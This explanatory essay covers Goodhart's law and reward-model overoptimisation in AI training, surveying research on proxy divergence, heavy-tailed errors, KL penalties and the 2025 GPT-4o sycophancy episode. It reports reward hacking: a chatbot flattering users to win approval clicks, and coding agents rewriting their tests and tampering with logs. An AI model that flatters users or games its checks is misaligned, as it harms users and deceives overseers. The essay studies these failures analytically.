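# Optimising a proxy for human values, and specifying values by reflective questions instead of extreme hypotheticals

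## What it means to optimise a proxy for human values

A proxy is a measure or scoring function that someone optimises in place of what people value. For example, a university department wants its members to do good research, but research quality is hard to measure, so the department counts publications. The publication count is the proxy, and the qualities it stands for, such as originality and significance, are the department's target values. Similarly, schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare.

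Proxies are often useful. A department has to hire and promote people whether or not it counts anything, and in ordinary circumstances a publication count carries some information about who does good work. Problems start when the department tries to raise the count. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth explains that the drive for more publications at first also improves research. But researchers have limited time, and the count leaves out how original or significant a paper is, so they put less effort into those qualities and publish many variations on one paper. Publications keep rising while the research gets worse. Proxy divergence is this loss of agreement between a proxy and its target as someone optimises the proxy.

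How far a proxy is likely to diverge from the value it stands for depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. A department that picks the better-published of two applicants applies very little pressure. One that picks the best-published of two thousand applies much more, and the applicant it picks is bound to be unusual in some way. They may be brilliant, or just very good at splitting one result into several papers.

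The same problem is more severe in AI systems. Nobody can write down exactly what people value, so developers give a system a proxy, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well on it. This search can cover far more options than any hiring committee could, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, regard the problem as especially critical for AI.

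### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart came up with it while working on monetary policy at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to target an intermediate quantity, the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, and Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the count that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the jump in inflation would have loosened some of them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

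At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside and, by his own account, based it on a few limited observations and no deeper analysis. In Radix UK's *Big data*, an interviewer quotes him as reckoning that the line has made him better known than hundreds of more serious articles have. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which she wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities.

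In Goodhart's own explanation, people under a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set the target want to claim success. Teachers who teach to the test fit this pattern. But a proxy can also fail without anyone gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms (selection for noise, a move into unfamiliar extremes, interference with causes, and gaming by other agents), and the first two require only strong enough selection for high scores. This matters for AI because the selection may be done by a training algorithm, which has nothing to gain from claiming success.

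Goodhart's law is also not a theorem. It doesn't specify how far a proxy can be optimised before it fails, and Neth points out that in some cases the proxy and the true value reach their maximum together, so optimising the proxy does not harm the true value. It is more useful to ask under what conditions a proxy fails, and how badly.

### How a reward model is learned

The most widely used example of a proxy for human values comes from chatbots. Each chatbot is built on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, and developers shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then show people pairs of responses to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a second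 model, the reward model, to the choices. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model gives each response a single number, *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

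P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen, while a response that leads by two points has a probability of about 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The method is attractive because nobody has to explain what makes a response good, and people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write down a rule for good ones.

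The reward model's score is a proxy because the model predicts which response a rater would pick, and developers then treat a high score as a sign that the response is good. Lambert points out that this assumes the preferences of human labellers in a controlled setting mirror the desires of the people who will later use the system. On his account, even a reward model trained almost perfectly with present tools is at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs in use. If developers optimise the score hard enough, the chatbot becomes less useful even as the score keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Here the model does get better at earning reward, but reward was the wrong thing to improve.

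An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how this can pass unnoticed. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. It had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new signal seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was an early assessment that did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so they are only a likely contributor. Before release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who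 tried the update liked it.

Developers now get rewards from AI judges as well as human ratings, and for mathematics and programming they also use automatic checkers that test whether an answer is right. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that all of these rewards are proxies. An AI judge has its own blind spots, and a checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

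### Why a proxy falls short

Wang and colleagues write *r\**(x, y) for the true objective, which is how good response *y* to request *x* is by the standard the developers care about, and *r̃*(x, y) for the proxy reward. They call the difference between the two the proxy gap. A gap can be harmless. If every response scored exactly three points too high, training would come out the same, because only differences between scores affect how responses rank. A gap does harm when the proxy ranks responses in the wrong order. This can happen because the proxy leaves something out or mismeasures what it includes, or because the value behind it is imprecise.

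Neth illustrates omission with a small model. Suppose people care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the value of a state of the world is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited by the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of either good uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best available state has about 3.32 of each, for a total value of roughly 6.6. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure and somebody optimises happiness alone, starting from a state with 3 of each, which has a value of 6. Happiness rises to about 4.25, but beauty falls to zero because any resources used for beauty could produce more happiness instead. The total value therefore falls to 4.25, even though happiness really did increase and was measured correctly. A proxy that includes every relevant feature but weighs them wrongly can have similar results.

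A proxy can also cover the right thing but measure it badly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Raters get tired and click on the wrong response. A learned reward model adds further errors. Lambert gives the example of rare text fragments that raise the score when repeated, because of some quirk in the model's training, although no rater asked for them. Omission and mismeasurement often occur together. A thumbs-up leaves out whether the advice was sound, and it may also record momentary pleasure as a considered opinion.

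Better instruments and longer lists of features help with both of these. They help much less when the value concept is imprecise, meaning that people agree on how to use the word in familiar cases but have never settled how to use it in some unfamiliar ones. "Respect" is an example. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to judge whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples on a small grid where each of four agents owned an orchard. Everyone knows roughly what respect requires at a dinner table, but it is less obvious whether it allows an agent to take an apple from the orchard of another agent that never moves. The participants' judgements differed widely.

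Disagreement alone does not prove imprecision, since each participant might have had an exact idea of respect that differed from the others'. But Blair and colleagues draw on psychological research which suggests that in new and complex settings people construct their preferences when asked, instead of recalling existing ones. If so, there was nothing definite before the question for a measurement to get right or wrong.

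Imagine that engineers learn to copy human minds onto computers, but imperfectly, so that each copy loses a year of memories or has a subtly changed personality. This situation is morally underdefined, meaning that it is so unlike familiar ones that people's values don't settle whether the person has survived, or whether people in a world of such copies have defeated death. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written a lot about such cases, compares them with scientific concepts that had to change when the evidence did. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he says that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several. If "survival" or "respect" has several, more data about how people ordinarily use the word may fit all of them equally well.

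The notation *r\** hides this difficulty because it implies that every response has a definite true score. That may be correct, since there could be a right answer about the imperfect copies that people have not found yet. People dispute whether target values are exact, and the answer affects what it means for a proxy to be accurate.

### Two meanings of "extreme"

Imprecision causes the most trouble in extreme cases, and "extreme" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. It can describe the state of the world that someone has to judge. The copied minds are extreme in this sense, and so is an outcome Yudkowsky (2004) warns of in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where an AI trained to make humans smile fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Almost everyone would readily call the smiley faces a disaster, so an extreme state isn't always hard to judge. People struggle to reach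 a verdict on extreme states like the copied minds, which are good in some respects and strange in others.

"Extreme" can also describe the conditions under which someone judges. A philosopher may ask what a person would want given full knowledge and unlimited time to think. The answer, if there is one, gives the person's idealised values. Yudkowsky, for example, proposes having an AI act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster".

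A question can involve extreme conditions of judgement without an extreme state of the world, or an extreme state without extreme conditions of judgement. Whether a town should build a bypass is an ordinary question, but one can ask what the residents would want after a thousand years of study. A resident can also say what she thinks of a world of copied minds, knowing only what she knows now. Her present concepts may not apply to a state that extreme. With extreme conditions of judgement, one may wonder whether the imagined judge still has much to do with her, and how anybody could find out what that judge would conclude. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong asks what people would think on meeting a new problem for the first time, and sets aside what they would think if they were smarter.

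Reflective questioning is an alternative to relying on either kind of extreme. It means asking actual people questions that make them examine and revise their value judgements, either through Armstrong's short questions or through guided dialogues like those Blair and colleagues tested. Respondents keep their existing knowledge and abilities, and the questions can begin near cases they already understand.

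## How choosing by a proxy pulls it away from its target

Choosing by a proxy can mislead even when the proxy's errors are unbiased. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a test whose errors raise scores as often as they lower them. The applicant with the top score is probably able but was probably also lucky, so on average top scorers will turn out less able than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms they describe by which optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and a proxy. They consider it the most fundamental because no inexact measure can avoid it.

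### The four mechanisms

A short calculation gives the size of the regressional effect. Suppose an applicant's score *M* is the sum of their true ability *G* and an error *Z*, which are independent and both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and the same spread. If an applicant scores 4, their expected ability and expected error must add up to 4. These are equal because ability and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so the applicant's expected ability is only 2.

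Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general version, which for averages of zero reads:

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*Z*))

Var is the variance, the square of the spread. If the spread of the errors is a third of the spread of ability, a score of 4 predicts an ability of 3.6. If the two spreads are equal, a score of 6 predicts an ability of 3, and a score of 8 predicts 4. The gap between score and predicted ability grows with the score, but predicted ability keeps rising too. The employer should therefore still hire the top scorer, even though that person will be less able than their score suggests.

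Extremal Goodhart is more serious. It occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the examples that a reward model learned from, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even at lengths beyond those examples, where extra length adds nothing.

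Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Even if the model is perfectly accurate, enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there, so the old measurements will no longer predict how much power a site can produce.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras and killed them for the money, and there ended up being more cobras than before. An AI system can exploit a measure in the same way. Wang and colleagues list coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work, and others that tamper with logs.

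The mechanisms often occur together but call for different remedies. More careful measurement reduces regressional error, but it does little to stop people who game the measure, such as cobra breeders, because they will study the new measure too.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

The regressional effect gets worse when some options are harder to judge than others. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, describes a raffle whose winner may choose one prize. One prize is a book worth 10, and the winner can estimate its value with a typical error of 1. The other prizes are widgets worth 1, and the typical error on each is 4. If there are ten widgets with independent errors, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about 7 on average, and the winner will usually take the book. If there are a hundred, the best-looking widget will seem to be worth about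 11 on average, and the winner will usually take it instead of the book.

The loss in this example comes from taking the highest of many estimates, which favours options with large upward errors, even though no single estimate is biased. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. If the winner knows how noisy the estimates are, they can correct for it by marking down the widgets' apparent values, but the correction is only as good as their knowledge of the noise.

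Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. Suppose an AI system optimises *U*, a proxy for the target values *V*. If it searches a trillion plans for the highest *U*, it will tend to choose one where *U* far exceeds *V*. This can happen even if the system bears no ill will towards anyone. A more capable system searches more plans and so finds rarer and larger overestimates.

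Yudkowsky argues that the problem remains even if the system treats *U* as an estimate of *V* and improves it as evidence comes in, because somebody must first define what counts as evidence about *V*. If that definition contains a mistake, the search will find plans that exploit it.

This is not true of all imperfect proxies. The employer's test was imperfect, but the applicant with the highest score was still the best choice however many people applied. The problem in the raffle was that large errors were concentrated on poor options. Whether more selection merely disappoints or does actual harm depends on how the errors are distributed, and above all on how common very large errors are.

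### How rare, large errors change the result

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values. As values become more extreme, their probability falls very fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of city sizes or financial losses.

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an error, and some option scores 10. If both parts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an even split of 5 and 5 is roughly seventy billion times as likely as a split of 0 and 10, so a very high score is a sign of high quality. Suppose instead that the probability of each part falls with the fourth power of its size. A split of 1 and 9 is about sixty times as likely as an even one. One part probably accounts for nearly the whole score, and if errors have the heavier tail, that part is probably the error.

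El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assume that the score's error is independent of the goal and study how the goal and the score are related among the options with the highest scores. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between the goal and the score shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly, and the average value of the goal keeps rising.

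If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, selecting harder eventually stops helping. Once an exponential error exceeds a given size, the expected further excess is the same whatever that size is. Good and bad options that pass a high threshold therefore exceed it by the same expected amount, and raising the threshold no longer separates them. The average goal value of the selected options then stays constant, at a level that can be quite high if the errors are small.

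When the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, more selection eventually does harm. In the version that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, errors above a given size exceed it by two thirds of that size on average. Suppose an option needs a score of at least 10 to be selected. An option whose true value is 1 needs an error of at least 9, and such options score 16 on average when selected. An option whose true value is 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such options average about 16.7 when selected. Among the selected options, the worse ones therefore score higher on average. As selection increases, the average true value of the selected options first rises, then falls back to what picking at random would give.

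If the goal and the error both have heavy tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. The proxy becomes an excellent guide at the extremes if the goal's tail is heavier, but its correlation with the goal turns negative if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier.

All of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Even the worst case then only returns the goal to its unselected average, so selection can do worse than random choice only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of the goal, but their tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. Stronger selection then lowers the average goal without limit.

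A correlation measured in ordinary conditions gives little warning of this. The analysis suggests that with power-law errors, it can be counterproductive to select more strictly than a certain fraction, calculated from the correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is about the top 49 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume a bounded goal, however, and in the example with two heavy tails the harm begins only after far stricter selection.

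El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users get hooked on what they have already seen. The proxy uses the same formula as the true measure of satisfaction, except that it underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the two measures have a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score is 56,539, but the candidate with the highest proxy score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986. They consider the simulation too simple to be compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that one wrong parameter can be enough to make the candidate with the best proxy score a poor choice by the true measure.

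### Penalising drift from the original model

Developers who train chatbots with human feedback already have a safeguard against overoptimisation. They let the training algorithm raise the reward, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average reward − λ × KL(new model, original model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, weighted by the new probabilities and measured in nats. λ sets how heavily drift from the original model counts. Keeping the model close to the original is meant to also keep it close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is reliable.

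*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail when the reward has a heavy tail. A new model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift, while being no more useful than the original. It does this by very rarely producing replies that are vastly overrated. Suppose the original model gives a reply overrated by more than one million points once in a trillion times. A new model that does so once in 100,000 times, and is otherwise unchanged, gains at least 10 points of average reward. The drift is less than 0.0002 nats, because 99,999 out of 100,000 replies are just as before.

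The same strategy fails if the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. To gain 10 points on average from replies with an error above 1,000, the model would have to produce them one time in a hundred. Such replies were so unlikely to begin with that this would mean a divergence of about 5,000 nats from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy rise without limit.

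To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for text that would earn unusually high rewards from the larger model. A chatbot that produced the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would drift by about 13 nats and gain only a few hundredths of a point in reward.

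This is reassuring about those two models but not conclusive. A light-tailed reward only suggests light-tailed errors, and the guarantee also needs errors that are independent of true value, a condition the authors think real systems violate. Their negative theorem is not conclusive either, because it shows only that bad low-drift models exist, and training may not find them. They conclude that the drift penalty cannot by itself explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

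### A worked example with three replies

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses a toy example to illustrate the effect of the penalty. A model can give three replies to a request, A, B and C. The original model gives A and B 49 per cent of the time each, and C 2 per cent. The probabilities that the replies are acceptable to users are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

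The proxy reward is 60 per cent acceptability and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that C has in abundance. The scores are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. The proxy would look good in a test on the original model's replies, where its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88, because its only serious error is on C, which that model hardly ever produces.

Training with a drift penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/λ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and so stronger optimisation. Gans calculates the starting point and the limit, and the same formula gives the steps between them:

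| Strength of optimisation (1/λ) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 120 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 0.626 | 0.745 |
| 160 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.639 | 0.429 |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

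Mild optimisation does what the developers wanted. B scores much worse than A, so it soon disappears, while C is still too rare to matter. Stronger optimisation can then raise the proxy score only by replacing A with C, which scores 0.02 points higher. The proxy score rises at every step, mostly early on, while acceptability climbs to about 0.86 and then falls to 0.4.

Every score lies between 0 and 1, so there are no heavy tails. Acceptability still ends up far below its starting point because the error depends on quality. The proxy overrates the worst reply and underrates the other two. Developers who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress.

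### Measurements on reward models

Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this pattern in language models. Tracking true quality with human ratings at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

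They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fit the gold score *R*:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

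reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes the losses that eventually overtake them. On the best-of-*n* curve, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000. It still held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

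Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made little difference to the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A drift penalty didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, though the authors warn that this result may depend on their settings.

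Gao and colleagues use the four mechanisms to explain the curves. Regressional error would reduce the early gains but could never make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the responses move away from those the proxy was trained on. They think their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and caution that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

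The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices between responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* sampling reached, with *n* up to 8,192.

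They also derived a ceiling. Suppose that the gold scores of possible responses are normal with spread σ, that a developer has *M* comparisons, and that the trained model may drift by at most *K* nats. The average improvement can then be no more than

σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. The two terms have a simple interpretation. Picking the best of *N* responses costs roughly log *N* nats of drift, so a small *K* limits how many responses one can effectively choose among. The comparisons impose a limit of their own, because *M* pairs contain at most 2*M* different responses, and in this model the data carry no information about any others. Once the drift allowance exceeds what the data can support, further drift brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

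The measured peaks grew about as slowly as the ceiling suggests. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so for that proxy the data show that growth is slow but not its exact form. Collecting more comparisons is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40 per cent.

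The results held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. But they found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer working with real people cannot see. Both this experiment and the original one also use the gold model as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the labels themselves may differ from what people want, and the experiments cannot capture that second gap.

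### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The second gap matters most when the reward comes from ordinary users. In the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, a proxy that predicted users' clicks perfectly could still have produced flattery, because users give flattering answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI described the withdrawn model as also fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions, and raised concerns about users' mental health and emotional over-reliance.

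The clicks were a reasonable thing to measure. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's view that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said the failure came from focusing too much on short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

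Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, quotes OpenAI's early assessment that the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this, because each adds a little pressure in the same direction and the harm may appear only when they are combined.

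The checks before release had some of the same weaknesses as the reward. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had asked testers to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. The trial with users was not an independent check either, because it measured whether users liked the model over a short period, which is very close to what the thumbs-up signal had rewarded in training. A model that exploits a flaw in the proxy will also pass a test that has the same flaw. The expert testers who felt that something was off were using a different standard, and their judgement turned out to be better evidence.

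The episode is a weaker test of the theory than the experiments with gold models, because nobody has published a curve of true quality against optimisation for GPT-4o. But it shows that the problem can reach a widely used product whose makers knew about the problem and ran several kinds of checks.

### Does the curse apply to every agent with imperfect values?

Turner disagrees with people who infer from Goodhart's Curse that an AI system whose values are even slightly off will, given enough power, destroy everything people care about. He thinks this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to his brother, who he believes cares about him in a human and imperfect way. If his brother became a superintelligent dictator, Turner would still expect the future to hold a lot of value for him, even if it might be bad for other reasons. If the argument were right, that future would be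 worthless to Turner unless his brother's concern for him were perfect.

Turner argues that the optimizer's curse arises from one particular way of making decisions. An agent that rated an enormous number of plans and carried out the highest-rated one would pick a plan whose rating was badly mistaken. But a person who cares about their brother doesn't decide that way, and has good reason not to start if they understand the curse. Turner adds that he would also refuse to improve his own mind in ways he could foresee would make him betray his brother.

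Turner wrote the essay as a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky, who replies that people avoid the worst of the curse only because they don't search hard enough. Turner answers that this Yudkowsky hasn't defined "powerful search" or argued that advanced AI systems must work that way. Turner seems to be right that the reply concedes an important point. If the damage depends on how an agent searches, imperfect values alone are not enough to produce it, and which systems search in the dangerous way is an open question.

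The mathematics supports Turner on this point. The raffle winner loses by comparing a hundred estimates and taking the highest. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, the harm also comes from keeping only the highest-scoring options. Those results even suggest that Turner concedes too much, since an agent that searches for the highest score does well when errors are light-tailed and independent.

His objection is less reassuring about systems trained on a proxy. Best-of-*n* sampling is exactly the procedure he warns against, and Gans lists it among the ways developers choose outputs in deployed systems. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning need not rate any plans when it answers a question, yet the gold scores of such models also fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Training had already selected for high proxy scores, and the finished model had the habits that earned them. GPT-4o could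 flatter users without searching for the most flattering reply. Assessing a trained system therefore requires asking what the training selected for as well as how the system makes decisions.

The brother is an awkward example here. Evolution selected very hard for reproductive success but, as Turner himself notes, did not produce people who care about reproductive success itself. It did produce brothers who care about each other, which suggests that a crude selection process can lead to stable and generous values. This turned out well for the brothers, but developers are in evolution's position, and they need the system to care about what they intended.

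The evidence about the brother is also weak. It rests on Turner imagining how he would act with far greater abilities, and he grants in a footnote that people may find it hard to increase their intelligence while keeping their values. He has since added a warning that he now considers the essay's presentation somewhat confused. These doubts don't undermine the narrower claim that having imperfect values does not by itself doom an agent to the curse.

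Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. They argue that limited data, limited computing power and the difficulty of stating human goals always leave some gap between what developers intend and what a trained system does. They think nobody can describe that gap well enough to rule out the dangerous kinds of error, or to predict when more optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

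Maier and colleagues' premise about ignorance is sound, since developers don't see a gold score. But their view that severe divergence is plausibly the default goes beyond the theorems, which show what follows from each kind of error but not how common each kind is. They also stress that training almost never yields a system that fully satisfies its objective, which helps Turner's case, because such a system may not relentlessly seek high proxy scores either. It may have learned something closer to an imperfect brother's concern, or a habit that only looked like that concern during training, and the training reward may not distinguish the two.

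## When a slightly wrong value function leads to catastrophe

An agent whose values are slightly wrong may do no harm while it has few options. But suppose it optimises a fixed value function with a small error until no further change to the world would raise its score. That function is a catastrophic proxy if this leaves target value at its lowest possible level. Several papers work out which errors make a proxy catastrophic in simplified worlds. Their results are mostly bleak, but they depend on assumptions about what is possible in those worlds and how hard the agent optimises.

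### Leaving out something people care about

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food did too. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) treat the wish as an incomplete description of what Midas wanted and study when such descriptions cause harm.

In the model, a state of the world *s* is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, but it also raises the state's cost, *C*(*s*). A state is feasible if *C*(*s*) is at most zero and no feature is below its lowest possible level. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. An AI system changes the state bit by bit, using any method that makes the proxy score eventually approach its highest feasible level.

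Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The total is 18. If the system takes equally from the two features it ignores, the total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The system can still increase the proxy, so it continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two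 features they put in the proxy.

They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. Suppose the system has settled on a state that still contains some diversity. Maintaining diversity takes resources, so reducing it slightly frees some that the system can use to increase revenue. This raises the proxy score, because the proxy includes revenue and ignores diversity. The system therefore hadn't reached the highest proxy score, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. The same argument works for any omitted feature above its minimum.

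Much depends on the assumption that every feature always takes resources. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee complains that assumptions of this kind "are doing a lot of work" without enough explanation. These assumptions rule out features that support one another. For example, a restaurant that wants to serve as many meals as possible has a reason to keep its cooks healthy even if its proxy doesn't mention health, though only as healthy as the cooking requires.

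The theorem also doesn't prove that anything bad happens. Neth gives an example in which two features share five units of resources, so that *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the true value is *x* + 2*y*. A proxy that counts only *y* will drive *x* to zero, which is what people should want, because each unit does twice as much good when spent on *y*.

The theorem also covers more than incomplete lists. Neth points out that it still applies if people care only about *x* and the proxy is another quantity *y* that has so far risen and fallen with *x*. Because *x* and *y* compete for the same resources, optimising *y* eventually drives *x* to its minimum. A correlation can therefore break down under optimisation even if everyone measures both quantities perfectly.

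### When the loss outweighs the gain

To find out when omission does serious harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, ignoring the features' minimum levels, and have a true utility of at least *u*. Their condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that this set is closed and bounded for every *u*. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to their paper, explains loosely that a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. With some technical assumptions, strongly diminishing returns are enough to guarantee this, meaning that as a feature increases, the utility it adds per unit increase in *C* falls almost to zero.

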